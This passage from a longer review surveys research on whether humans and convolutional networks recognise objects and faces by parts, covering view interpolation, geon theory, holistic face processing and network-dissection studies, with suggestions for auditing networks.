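Here the w's are weights and σ sets how far each stored view generalises. If the total exceeds a threshold, the model classifies the image as a view of that object. Because the responses overlap, the model can also recognise the object from views between the stored ones, which is why this is called view interpolation.

For a simple example, measure the difference between views in degrees of rotation, as though the viewpoints lay on a flat map. Let σ be 30° and both weights 1. The model has stored two views of an object 60° apart, one from the front and one from further round to the side. A new view halfway between them is 30° from each, so the score is

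exp(−30²/1,800) + exp(−30²/1,800) = 0.61 + 0.61 ≈ 1.21.

A view 30° beyond the second stored view is 90° from the first, which gives 0.61 + 0.01 = 0.62. The model should therefore be better at recognising views between the stored ones than beyond them. A full three-dimensional model of the object would make both equally easy to recognise.

Bülthoff and Edelman trained people on moving images of unfamiliar objects, such as bent wires, from two viewpoints 75° apart. They then showed still images of the same object or a similar one and asked whether it was the object from the training. Some test views lay between the trained viewpoints, some beyond them on the same circle, and some at right angles to that circle, as when someone who has walked around a statue looks at it from above.

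| Test view | Error rate, horizontal training | Example score | Error rate, vertical training | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between | 9.4% | 1.21 | 17.9% | 0.65 |
| Beyond | 17.8% | 0.62 | 35.1% | 0.32 |
| At right angles | 26.9% | 0.37 | 21.7% | 0.61 |

People made the fewest errors on views between the trained ones, whether the trained viewpoints lay side by side or one above the other. The order of the other two views depended on which arrangement was used. Bülthoff and colleagues explain this by giving vertical and horizontal differences different weights. The example scores in the table count each degree of vertical rotation as 1.5 degrees, and that change alone puts them in the same order as people's accuracy. The 1.5 and the 30° are invented, so the example only illustrates the explanation and doesn't test it. But the researchers' own model produced a similar pattern of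 errors on the same task.

In another experiment, letting people see the objects in stereo lowered their average error rate on new views from 14.0% to 8.1%, perhaps because flat pictures had given them too little information about depth. Errors still rose as the object turned away from the views people had learned.

Bent wires are unusual objects, however, because their pieces are all alike and only the angles between them distinguish one wire from another. A follower of Biederman would expect people to find them hard to recognise, because they have no distinctive geons. When the psychologist Martha Farah and her colleagues filled in similar wire shapes with a smooth clay surface, people recognised them from new angles far more accurately. Bülthoff and colleagues themselves conclude that their evidence is strongest for telling similar objects apart. But people also name familiar objects,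 such as tricycles, more slowly from unusual angles.

### The argument over three conditions

In 1993 Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein gave three conditions under which people should recognise an object equally well from two viewpoints. The object must divide readily into geons, its structural description must differ from those of the other objects in the task, and the same description must be available from both viewpoints, so that no geon appears or disappears as the object turns.

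In two of their experiments, people named line drawings of common objects, then named them again from the same or a different angle. Changing the angle hardly affected naming times. In another experiment, the researchers took ten drawings of bent paper clips and replaced the middle segment of each with a different geon. With ordinary clips, people had made so many errors that their reaction times were almost meaningless. With the added geons, rotation slowed responses by only about 18 milliseconds per quarter turn, or one second per 5,000 degrees.

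Michael Tarr and Heinrich Bülthoff objected on two grounds. First, the paper clips formed a small set, so people could learn to look for the one feature that distinguished each clip. Colour would likewise identify an object from any angle if the only possibilities were a red, a green and a blue one, but that would not show that people recognise objects in general by colour. Second, people have seen the common objects, such as chairs and cars, from all sides, so they could have stored enough views for any new picture to be close to one of them.

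Tarr (1995), in *Rotating objects to recognize them*, notes that practice often makes the effect of orientation disappear, and that there are two possible explanations. People may have formed a description of the object that does not depend on viewpoint, or they may have added the practised views to their memory. To test which was right, Tarr taught people to name a few invented objects built from similar parts and had them practise at a fixed set of angles until they were about equally fast at all of them. He then introduced new angles without warning. If people had formed a description that did not depend on viewpoint, they should have been just as fast at the new angles, but they were slower the further the object had turned from the nearest practised view.

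Biederman and Gerhardstein replied in 1995 that structural descriptions had a special status in reducing the effects of rotation, and that their critics had misread the theory as giving each everyday name a single structural description. Biederman later added that the paper-clip results supported the intended point, because people had found and used the distinctive geons without being told to. He also argued that people seeing an object for the first time can't know which features will distinguish it from others, so they need a default way to describe it, which he thinks is by its geons.

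He and Moshe Bar then ran an experiment that answers the objection about small, familiar sets. People saw two pictures of an invented two-part object in sequence and judged whether the objects were the same. In some pairs a geon had changed, for example from a straight cylinder to a curved one. In others only a measurement had changed, such as the cylinder's length. The researchers chose changes that were equally easy to spot when the object was not turned, and each person saw each sequence only once. Turning the object by an average of 57° raised the error rate by 2% for changes of geon and by 44%, to worse than guessing, for changes of measurement. In a related finding, neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys responded more to a changed geon than to a changed measurement, although the changed geon altered the image less.

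This is the best evidence for Biederman's side, because the view-interpolation model gives no special weight to differences in kind over differences in degree. But it isn't quite evidence for viewpoint invariance. *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition* (1997), by William Hayward and Tarr, reports two experiments that met all three conditions from 1993, and people still became slower and less accurate as the difference in viewpoint grew. Biederman and Bar (2000) answer that these losses in speed and accuracy were modest, and that in many poses the smaller geon was hard to separate from the larger one.

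That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whenever rotation unexpectedly impairs recognition, defenders can say that some geon was hard to see. By 2001 Biederman accepted that rotation often impairs recognition slightly even when objects have distinctive geons. He also pointed out that his theory had always predicted some impairment, because turning an object hides some parts and reveals others, and he remarked that he should probably count as the originator of view-based theories. The remaining question was less whether rotation matters than what people store about each view.

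### What the task itself demands

Both sides had treated human performance as evidence of what people store. Tjan and Legge (1998), in *The viewpoint complexity of an object-recognition task*, show that part of the effect of viewpoint comes from the objects themselves. They simulated an ideal observer, a program that compares a noisy image with every known view of three objects and picks the most probable object. As the number of possible views per object increased, the program needed a clearer image to be right 79% of the time, but beyond a certain number, further views made no difference. They call this number the view complexity of the task. A low view complexity means each view is a good guide to the others, whatever kind of representation the observer uses.

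| Three objects of this type | Views needed per object | Effect of viewpoint on people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple solids | 700 | Little |
| Mechanical parts | 920 | Little |
| Upright faces, seen from the front half | 3,400 | Moderate |
| Bent wires | More than 25,000 | Strong |
| Smooth, twisted "peas" | More than 25,000 | Strong |
| Wires with a different solid on each | More than 25,000 | Little |

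In the first five rows, the demands of the task largely predict how well people do. Biederman mostly used objects that are easy to recognise from any angle, whereas Bülthoff and his colleagues mostly used objects for which this is hard. Their results could therefore have differed even if all their participants had used the same kind of representation.

In the last row, the task does not predict what people do. These objects are like Biederman and Gerhardstein's altered paper clips. An ideal observer would use both the wire and the solid, since both carry information, and would need many views. People apparently ignore the wire and identify the object by the solid. Tjan and Legge suggest that the visual system can process only a limited amount in a given time and gives up some accuracy for speed. When Tarr and colleagues put several solids on each wire, so that no single solid identified the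 object, viewing angle again affected people's recognition.

View complexity also depends on which objects the observer has to tell apart. Distinguishing three wires from one another needed more than 25,000 views per object, while the same type of wire in a set with a wedge and a cylinder needed about 12. Any description of an object, or a way of recognising it, as independent of viewpoint should therefore specify the alternatives.

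### What steady performance can't prove

These experiments show why it is risky to infer a representation from behaviour. An auditor might find that a network identifies a car equally well from every angle, but that result alone wouldn't show how the network does it. The network might have a structural description of the car, or it might have seen cars from every angle in training and learned something close to a set of views. The other classes might also be so different from cars that a patch of shiny paint is enough to identify one.

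The auditor could use Tarr's method and leave some angles out of the training data. A drop in accuracy at those angles would suggest that the network had relied on the views it was trained on. Adding similar cars as alternatives would show whether it had relied on a cue as crude as paint. Even if accuracy held up in both tests, the auditor couldn't conclude that the network had separate representations of wheels and doors, because many other properties stay the same when the angle changes. A drop wouldn't rule out parts either, since a wheel that has turned out of sight can't contribute to a structural description.

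### Informative pieces without names

Both sides in the debate could also be partly wrong about the units. Bülthoff and colleagues point out that people can recognise a pineapple by its pattern of spiny scales, which is neither a solid nor a view of the whole fruit. Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist whose earlier models had compared images with stored views, developed a more general version of this idea with his colleagues in the early 2000s. They cut patches, or fragments, out of training photographs and kept the ones that said most about the class of the object. For a fragment F and a class C, the measure is

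I(F; C) = H(C) − H(C | F),

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, and H(C | F) is the uncertainty that remains after checking whether the fragment is present.

Suppose half of a set of photographs show cars. The figures below are invented.

| Fragment | Found in cars | Found in other images | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short horizontal edge | 90% | 80% | 0.01 bits |
| The corner of a windscreen with some bonnet | 50% | 5% | 0.21 bits |
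| Almost a whole car | 4% | 0% | 0.02 bits |

The edge occurs nearly everywhere, so finding it is weak evidence of a car. A match to the picture of a whole car would be conclusive, but it hardly ever happens. The fragment in between is by far the most useful. Ullman and his colleagues likewise found that fragments of intermediate size were the most informative in real photographs of cars and faces.

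This procedure does not favour fragments that have names or end at creases. One fragment might coincide with a wheel, and another might include half a headlight and some of the bumper. An auditor could easily mistake a recogniser built from such fragments for one that works by semantic parts. But "windscreen" would be an inaccurate name for the second fragment in the table, because a car with a normal windscreen and an unusual bonnet might not match it.

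### Where the debate was left

In *Visual Object Recognition*, a review from the early 2000s, Tarr and Vuong describe a conflict between two goals. Recognition has to be stable enough that people can identify an unfamiliar bear as a bear, and sensitive enough that they don't mistake a poisonous fruit for an edible one. Solid parts give stability, but it is unclear how the visual system could recover them from a flat image. Local image features are easy to obtain and preserve fine differences, but they change when the object turns even slightly. Tarr and Vuong conclude that people recognise objects flexibly, at whatever level the task requires, and that the field has no comprehensive theory of how they do it. Tarr was a leading participant on one side of the debate, so he is not a neutral judge. But Biederman's position had moved in a similar direction, since he also accepted that people use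 measurements or remembered views when an object's geons aren't enough to identify it.

This research therefore gives part vocabularies limited support. The support is strongest when the parts or their arrangement differ in kind, as with a cup and a pail. It is much weaker for objects with the same parts in the same arrangement, such as two species of gull. Biederman also makes an exception for faces, which he thinks people tell apart by fine measurements across the whole face, even though eyes, noses and mouths are among the most familiar part names.

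## Whether people recognise faces part by part

Faces seem easy to divide into named parts, because creases in their surface mark off the eyes, nose and mouth. But every face has these parts in the same arrangement, so listing them doesn't distinguish Larry from Bob. To do that, people need something finer, such as the shape of Larry's nose, its distance from his mouth, or the look of his whole face. If they can recognise him without representing his nose separately, then "nose" names a part that their own recognition doesn't treat as a unit.

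### Larry's nose

To test whether people recognise faces part by part, Tanaka and Farah (1993), in *Parts and Wholes in Face Recognition*, define a holistic representation as one "without an internal part structure". Such a representation of a face contains information about the nose but has no separate component for it. A part-based representation of a house, by contrast, might link separate representations of the door, windows and roof. They allow that people may use both kinds, so they ask whether people rely on holistic representations more for faces than for other things.

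If people represent a portion of an object as a part, they should find that portion relatively easy to recognise on its own. Research on abstract line drawings gives this criterion some support. Fragments that formed natural parts helped people remember a whole drawing better than other fragments of the same size and complexity.

In the first experiment, 20 students learned the names of six normal faces and six scrambled ones, in which the nose might sit below and to the left of the mouth. The researchers built each set from three pairs of eyes, three noses and three mouths. Each feature appeared in two of the six faces, so none identified a face on its own. The students saw every face five times, for five seconds each, and then answered two kinds of question. "Which is Larry's nose?" came with two noses, and "Which is Larry?" came with two whole faces that differed only in the nose, so the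 whole faces contained no extra information for choosing between them.

Two further experiments, each with 20 new students, replaced the scrambled faces with upside-down faces and with houses. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | What people learned | Part alone | Part in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal faces | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | Scrambled faces | 71% | 64% |
| 2 | Upright faces | 65% | 74% |
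| 2 | Inverted faces | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | Faces | 65% | 77% |
| 3 | Houses | 81% | 79% |

Seeing the rest of the object helped only when the object was a normal, upright face. With scrambled faces, seeing the whole appeared to hurt, but the difference was within the range of chance.

This is good evidence that people treat faces differently, but weaker evidence that they don't represent the parts separately. People recognised isolated features from upright and inverted faces about equally well, at 65% and 64%. The difference appeared when they saw whole faces, and Tanaka and Farah themselves think the scrambled-face results reflect the availability of whole-face representations more than missing parts. Seeing the whole face helped a great deal, but people plainly knew something about the nose without it. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess, a score of 65% for isolated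 features means that they knew it 30% of the time, and 77% for whole faces means 54%.

Tanaka and Sengco (1997), in *Features and their configuration in face recognition*, then changed only the distance between the eyes. Their 24 students recognised 65% of features shown alone, 72% in a face with altered spacing and 77% in the face as they had learned it. Both faces in a test pair had the same spacing, so moving the eyes should not have affected anyone who compared the two mouths separately. Yet accuracy for mouths fell from 81% to 74%, and for noses from 72% to 70%. The combined fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it only suggests that moving the eyes affects recognition of the other features. Changing the spacing made no reliable difference with houses or inverted faces.

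### Composite faces and inverted faces

Another test measures whether people can ignore part of a face. In 1987 Andrew Young and his colleagues joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the person in the top half. People were slower when the halves lined up than when the researchers shifted one half sideways. The aligned halves seemed to fuse into a new person. When the pictures were upside down, alignment made no difference. Researchers now often use unfamiliar faces and ask whether two top halves are the same. People mistake identical top halves for different ones more often when the bottom halves differ, which is called the composite effect.

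In 1969 Robert Yin found that turning pictures upside down impaired recognition of faces more than recognition of other things, such as aeroplanes and buildings. This is called the inversion effect. An inverted face keeps all its parts and their positions relative to one another, so missing parts can't explain the effect. Many psychologists concluded that people match upright faces to a template for the whole face, which an inverted face doesn't fit.

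All three effects are easy to reproduce. Leong, Ismail and Estudillo (2026), in *Task-specific associations between holistic processing and individual differences in face memory*, tested 202 young adults in Britain and Malaysia:

| Effect | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole | Feature in a whole face: 78% | Feature alone: 68% |
| Inversion | Upright: 79% | Inverted: 54% |
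| Composite | Halves misaligned: 81% | Halves aligned: 74% |

If one mechanism produced the inversion, part-whole and composite effects, a person with a large effect on one task should tend to have large effects on the others. The inversion and part-whole effects were weakly correlated, at 0.19, but the composite effect was related to neither (0.01 and −0.12). The composite effect also had almost no relation to how well people remembered faces, whereas the other two effects were related to it. Some of these low correlations may be due to measurement error, since the reliability of the three effects was only between 0.42 and 0.68. Leong and colleagues also note that only the composite task had trials with no correct match, so it may call for a different strategy. Even so, "holistic" seems to refer to several different things, and *Meanings, Mechanisms, and Measures of Holistic Processing*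 counts at least a dozen tasks that supposedly measure it.

### Parts that affect one another

Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015), in *Holistic face perception*, accept that the holistic effects in face recognition are real but doubt that a single template produces them. They offer two other explanations, both of which allow people to represent the parts separately.

One possible explanation is attention. The parts of a face move together when a person speaks or smiles, whereas someone can replace a chair's armrests without changing its cushions. People may therefore learn to attend to the whole face at once, until they can't help doing so. On this account, the bottom half of a composite face interferes because people can't ignore it, even if they represent the two halves separately.

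Several findings fit this explanation better than a template. In one experiment, people had trouble ignoring part of an unfamiliar object if they had just seen an aligned face, but not if they had just seen a misaligned one. It isn't obvious how a face template could affect an object that isn't a face. In another experiment, researchers kept the face halves aligned but put them on misaligned squares of different colours. This weakened the composite effect about as much as misaligning the halves themselves. TDLC, a research centre in San Diego, describes an experiment in which people studied the parts of a face in separate, unfacelike arrangements and still showed holistic effects later.

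With upright faces, the irrelevant half interfered even when people saw the face for only 50 milliseconds. With inverted faces, Jennifer Richler and her colleagues found no interference at 50 or 183 milliseconds, but they did find it at 800. More time shouldn't produce interference if an inverted face simply fails to fit the template, but it would give the irrelevant half a chance to interfere if people take in the parts one after another.

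But general habits of attention probably aren't the whole explanation. Leong and colleagues also measured how readily people see a large letter made of small letters, a standard test of attention to wholes, and found no relation to the composite effect. According to *A Review and Clarification of the Terms "holistic," "configural," and "relational"*, studies found no composite effect for dogs, even among dog experts.

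The other explanation is that people represent the features and their spacing separately, but each affects how they process the other. Rama Amishav and Ruth Kimchi asked people to sort faces by their features while the spacing varied, or by their spacing while the features varied. The irrelevant variation interfered in both cases. But people could sort faces by the nose and ignore changes in the mouth, which is hard to explain if they don't represent the nose and mouth separately.

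People with congenital prosopagnosia, a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces without any known brain damage, did the same sorting task without interference in either direction, so they seemed to handle features and spacing independently. Behrmann and colleagues also recall Oliver Sacks's patient Dr P., who looked at faces one feature at a time and recognised few of them, though he knew his brother by his square jaw and big teeth. His report that he used the jaw was probably accurate, but the same report from someone with ordinary face recognition would be harder to trust.

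Behrmann and colleagues admit that they haven't yet reconciled the two explanations, because people fail to ignore half a face in one task but can ignore a mouth in the sorting task. They suggest that this is because half a face contains both features and spacing, while the sorting task separated the two.

An invented example shows why effects of this kind can't rule out separate parts. Suppose a recogniser has a unit for noses, and the difference between Larry's nose and another nose produces a signal of 1. Another process multiplies this signal by 1 for the nose alone, by 1.5 for the nose in a face with the wrong spacing, and by 2 for the nose in a face with the right spacing. If the amount of random noise is the same each time, the recogniser will be least accurate for the nose alone and most accurate for the nose in the original face. Tanaka and Sengco found the same order, even though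 this recogniser has a separate nose unit. Its processing is configural, because the arrangement affects what it recognises, but its representation isn't holistic. *Facilitation and interference are asymmetric in holistic face processing* cites a similar point by the psychologist Bruno Rossion, who defines holistic processing as the integration of features into a single representation but notes that most of the evidence shows only that the features are interdependent.

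Recordings from monkeys are inconclusive on whether faces are recognised part by part. Tanaka and Farah describe neurons that respond to a face almost as strongly when one feature is missing, but stop responding when the features are scrambled. Other neurons respond to an eye by itself, which could be evidence for recognition by parts, but the neuroscientist Robert Desimone warned that such a cell might respond to any dark spot on a white background.

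### Describing a face and recognising it

If people don't recognise faces part by part, describing a face in words might make it harder to recognise. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, and others did an unrelated writing task. When they tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, the people who had described him were right about 25 percentage points less often. One explanation for this effect, called verbal overshadowing, is that describing the nose and chin leads people to look for that nose and chin in the photographs, when they would have done better to go by the whole face.

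Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, repeated the study in 31 laboratories. Their instructions mistakenly put the description task straight after the video. That matched another of the original experiments fairly well, so they kept those results and also ran the intended version in 22 of the laboratories.

| When people described the robber | Original loss | Loss in the replication | 95% interval |
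|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 22 points | 4.0 points | 0.9 to 7.2 |
| 20 minutes after the video, just before the line-up | 25 points | 16.3 points | 12.1 to 20.5 |

The original experiment in the first row had a delay of 10 minutes instead of 20. In the second version, all 22 laboratories found a loss. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing.

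A lower score needn't mean a worse memory, because the robber was always in the line-up and people who had become more cautious about choosing anyone would also have picked him less often. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore added line-ups without him in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. People who described him after 20 minutes were worse at telling him from innocent people, but those who described him immediately were not. The later descriptions also contained fewer distinctive details relative to generic ones, which may explain the loss without any switch from wholes to parts. *Why do words hurt*, a review of the effect, lists similar findings for colours and voices. A patch of colour has no parts to name, so a switch to parts can't explain every case.

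Describing a face can also help. Weatherford, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship*, gave students 30 seconds after each of a series of faces either to describe it or to do a task such as counting backwards. Descriptions improved later recognition, and descriptions of features helped about as much as descriptions of personality and attractiveness, so talking about parts does not always disrupt face recognition. Students who listed more features were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.12), but they were no better at remembering when they had seen the face. Verbal overshadowing is therefore poor evidence that people lack separate representations of face parts, though it does show that how well people describe a face may not match how well they recognise it.

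Descriptions of faces still carry useful information. In *Let's talk about faces*, pairs of people each had one photograph and talked to work out whether both showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about ten percentage points below people who could see both pictures. They were too ready to say the faces matched, perhaps because someone who hears about a feature tends to find it in their own picture. Hewitt and colleagues worry about the same bias in researchers who look for a familiar concept in a network.

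### From faces to networks

People talk easily about eyes and noses, but how well they recognise a nose depends on the face around it. A person who says "I knew him by his nose" may be sincere but wrong about how much the nose alone would have helped. Even in people, then, fluent talk about parts is weak evidence of how recognition works.

The fact that people recognise faces holistically doesn't imply that networks recognise things that way. People have years of practice with faces, and they don't recognise houses in the same way. A bird classifier learned from different examples for a different purpose, and it might rely on a single patch of plumage.

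An auditor could adapt Tanaka and Farah's method to test whether a network's use of a part depends on the rest of the object. The isolation audit already tests parts alone, but their design adds pairs of whole objects that differ in one part, and scrambled objects for comparison. The auditor could measure how much changing the beak alters the network's output when the beak is alone, on a normal bird and on a scrambled one. If the change mattered much more on the normal bird, the network's use of the beak would depend on the rest of the bird. This wouldn't show that the network lacks a beak unit, because the invented recogniser has a nose unit and would give the same result for noses. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the network's internal activity.

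## Whether networks have internal units for parts

To find out whether a network has a unit for beaks, an auditor needs a rule for matching units with names. The best known comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, including 234 parts as well as objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They then compared every unit in a network with every concept.

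### Matching a unit with a label

The comparison has three steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record how active the unit is at every location.
2. Keep the 0.5% of locations where it is most active. These make up the unit's active region, M.
3. Compare M with the region L that people labelled with the concept, adding up the areas over all the images:

overlap = (area in both M and L) / (area in M, L or both)

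Suppose we test a unit against "beak" on two photographs divided into small squares. In the first, the unit's active region covers 12 squares, the beak covers 8, and they share 6. In the second, the unit responds to a twig. The active region covers 8 squares, the beak covers 6, and they share none. The overlap across both photographs is 6 / (14 + 14), or 0.21.

Bau and colleagues count any score above 0.04 as a match, so this unit would be a beak detector. The standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size can meet it by sharing about 8% of their area. But a unit can also score low just because its active region is small. That region covers only 0.5% of all locations, so if torsos covered 5%, a unit that responded only to torsos could score at most about 0.1.

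The method can only return labels that are on its list. A unit might respond to the line where a dark throat meets a pale breast, which nobody has labelled. The program would then compare the unit with labels such as "bird", "head" and "black". If "bird" had the highest overlap, at 0.05, the program would call the unit a bird detector. If no label's overlap exceeded 0.04, the unit would get no label and seem uninterpretable. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can score badly because its concept is missing from the collection. In one of their examples, the program labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

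*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same work, reports a test of the program's labels on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. People could describe 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions written by people. Only 16 of the 194 descriptions named parts, while 114 named whole objects, perhaps because recognising places depends little on detecting parts.

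To show that these matches are not accidents of looking at many units, Bau and colleagues rotated the layer's activity at random. In a layer with one unit for wheels and one for grass, a rotation would produce two new units that each respond to a mixture of both. No information is lost, because a later layer can undo the rotation. In AlexNet, the number of different concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it. Training had therefore aligned some units with nameable concepts, although the network could perform almost as well without this alignment. So an auditor who finds no unit for a part can't conclude that the network has no information about it.

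### Which parts appeared in AlexNet

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested for parts more directly. They kept 105 parts from 16 object classes in PASCAL-Part, a dataset with outlines of object parts. They asked how well the filters of AlexNet, this time trained to detect objects, could serve as part detectors.

The researchers set up the test to favor the filters. They cropped each image to the object and used images from the network's own training data. Because a filter's receptive field rarely fits a part, they trained a separate program to move and resize the field into a box around the part. They also searched for the combination of filters that detected each part best. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped with the true box by at least 0.4. They scored detectors by average precision, which is high only when a detector finds most examples of a part with few false alarms.

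Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30 out of 100, which the researchers call a generous threshold. 71 parts passed a looser criterion, which ignored false alarms and required only that a combination of filters find half the examples of a part. So the filters often responded to a part, but also to many other things.

The scores for individual parts suggest that even the 34 may be too many:

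| Part | Best filter, first layer | Best filter, fifth layer | Best combination, fifth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Horse ear | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Average of all 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

A first-layer filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and responds to edges and colours, so it can't represent a horse's torso. It still scored 48.7 on the torso, because the torso fills much of the cropped image and the program had learned where to put the box. Without the program, first-layer filters scored zero on such parts. Heads are better evidence of internal units for parts, because their scores rose steeply between the first layer and the fifth.

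Parts also appeared more in some networks than in others. The average score was 24.2 for the network trained to detect objects, 23.2 for one trained to classify images and 18.1 for one trained to recognise scenes. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that networks learn parts to the degree their task requires. A deeper network, VGG-16, scored 26.1.

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as car door handles, so the researchers also asked people to name what the filters responded to. For each of the 256 filters in the fifth layer and each object class, an annotator saw the ten images that activated the filter most. If the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of them, the annotator named it. On average, 7% of the filters matched a semantic part of a given class, 3% matched something in the background and 10% matched something else, such as a colour or a portion of a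 part. For 78%, the annotators found no consistent concept.

The 7% is the average share of filters that match parts of a single class. A filter for wheels counts as a part filter for cars but not for cats. About 18 of the layer's 256 filters match parts of each class, which makes about 288 matches across the 16 classes. The figure could therefore mean that most filters match a part of some class, or that a few filters match parts of many. The researchers found some filters that match parts of more than one class, including filters that respond to wheels on both cars and bicycles. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. The researchers suspect that it responds to something people have no concept of, which would make it a candidate for one of Hewitt and colleagues' new words.

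### The filters that matter most

A network might have part filters but make little use of them. To test this, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set one filter at a time to zero and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. On average, only nine filters stood out for each class. Setting all nine to zero lowered the average class score by 48.6 points, from a starting value of 69.2, while setting all the others to zero lowered it by 28.8. Of the filters that stood out, 40% matched semantic parts.

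Part filters were almost six times as common among the filters that mattered most as among filters in general, which helps the case for human part names. The evidence comes from an intervention, so it also shows that the network used these filters.

Hewitt and colleagues could point to the remaining 60%. About 30% of the important filters responded consistently to something other than a part or the background, mostly portions of parts or several parts together. One bird filter, for instance, responded to the wing and tail together. Another 18% matched no concept at all. An audit written only in part names would miss more than half of the filters that matter most for a class. Ordinary words could still describe most of the 30%, at greater length, so the case for new words rests mainly on the 18%. Anyone who wants exact scores for parts has a reason to build a new classifier, since this one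 mixes part filters with others.

Most part filters also seem to matter little. Of the roughly 18 for each class, fewer than four were among the nine. The other 14 or so may be unused, like the beak unit in the toy network, or they may be redundant. Removing them all at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

The researchers also blacked out one part of the object at a time. Filters tended to be better at detecting the parts whose removal lowered the class score most, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers take this as evidence that networks learn the parts that are useful for recognition. But both measures also correlated with part size (0.87 for the effect of removal and 0.7 for detection), and holding size constant reduces the 0.65 to roughly 0.1. A few small parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, fit the researchers' explanation better, because filters detected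 them well despite their size.

### Parts spread over many units

Looking for one filter per part may underestimate what a network represents. Suppose one filter responds to wheels and clocks, and another to wheels and car doors. Neither is a good wheel detector alone, but when both are active there is probably a wheel. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues raised their average score from 19.0 to 24.2 by combining filters, but some improvement was guaranteed because they chose the combinations on the same images they used for scoring.

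In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested the idea without choosing combinations by hand. They recorded the activity of all the filters in a layer of VGG-16 at many locations in pictures of vehicles, which gave them a vector for each location with one number per filter. They scaled the vectors to the same length and grouped them into clusters, each representing a recurring pattern of activity across all the layer's filters. They used a cluster as a part detector by measuring how close the activity at a new location was to the cluster's centre.

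The best cluster for a part usually detected it better than the best single filter. On a dataset of vehicle parts that the researchers labelled themselves, using clusters instead of single filters raised average precision from 0.36 to 0.53 for cars, from 0.53 to 0.67 for motorbikes and from 0.75 to 0.83 for bicycles. By the researchers' rough count, the image patches looked alike for about 70% of clusters but only 30% of filters. Clusters also missed some information about parts. On a different set of labels for cars, they scored 0.45, while a classifier trained on the same activity with labelled examples scored 0.58.

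However, the clusters did not correspond one to one with named parts. There were at least four times as many clusters as parts, and several clusters often covered different portions of the same part. Many clusters also responded to two to four similar-looking parts, such as a car's side window and its front window. Others responded to sky or railway tracks. Many clusters were specific to a viewpoint, and testing each viewpoint separately raised the score for cars from 0.45 to 0.67. Such a cluster is more like a stored view of a part than a geon.

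The researchers also adapted their list of parts to what can be seen in a patch. Their 35 "parts" of a car include an oblique line on the bonnet and the combination of a side mirror, side window and windscreen. This makes the dataset a fairer test of whether the network has recurring patterns, but a weaker test of whether those patterns match the parts people normally name.

### Natural and unnatural cuts

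People also have a sense of where an object divides. Finding a broken shape among intact copies is harder when the break falls between two natural parts than when it falls elsewhere, apparently because the naturally divided shape looks more like the original. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, tested whether networks show the same effect.

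They gave VGG-16, trained to classify photographs, an intact shape and two broken versions of it. In each layer, they measured the distance between the activity for the intact shape and the activity for each broken one. If dₙ is the distance to the shape with a natural cut and dᵤ the distance to the shape with an unnatural cut, then

part index = (dᵤ − dₙ) / (dᵤ + dₙ).

With distances of 6 for the unnatural cut and 4 for the natural one, the index is 0.2. A positive index means that the natural cut changes the representation less, as it seems to in people. In VGG-16, the index became positive in the middle layers and negative in the later ones. The same network with random weights showed no such decline, so learning to classify objects seems to have removed the effect.

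In a second experiment, Jacob and colleagues used unbroken shapes. They chose seven that could each be divided naturally or unnaturally, and recombined the pieces to make 49 shapes of each type. They then used the differences between pieces to try to predict how different two whole shapes were. Natural pieces give better predictions for people, but they had little or no advantage for VGG-16, apart from a temporary one in some later layers. They conclude that the network doesn't systematically divide objects into parts, and they found the same in AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet.

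This result doesn't contradict the finding that AlexNet has filters for heads and wheels. The shapes were artificial, so the test concerns geometric parts. A network could learn what wheels look like without treating the joins of an unfamiliar shape as special. The distances also combine every unit in a layer, so a few part filters would hardly affect them. Jacob and colleagues judged each network by its final layer, where it has to separate classes, but part structure may be more useful in earlier layers. The result does count against the idea that these networks divide any object they are shown the way Biederman thinks people do.

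### Part structure without labels

All the trained networks that Jacob and colleagues tested had learned from labelled images. Networks can also learn from unlabelled images, through tasks made from the images themselves, such as restoring colours or solving jigsaw puzzles. Zhou and colleagues examined 12 early networks trained this way and found many units for textures but relatively few for objects.

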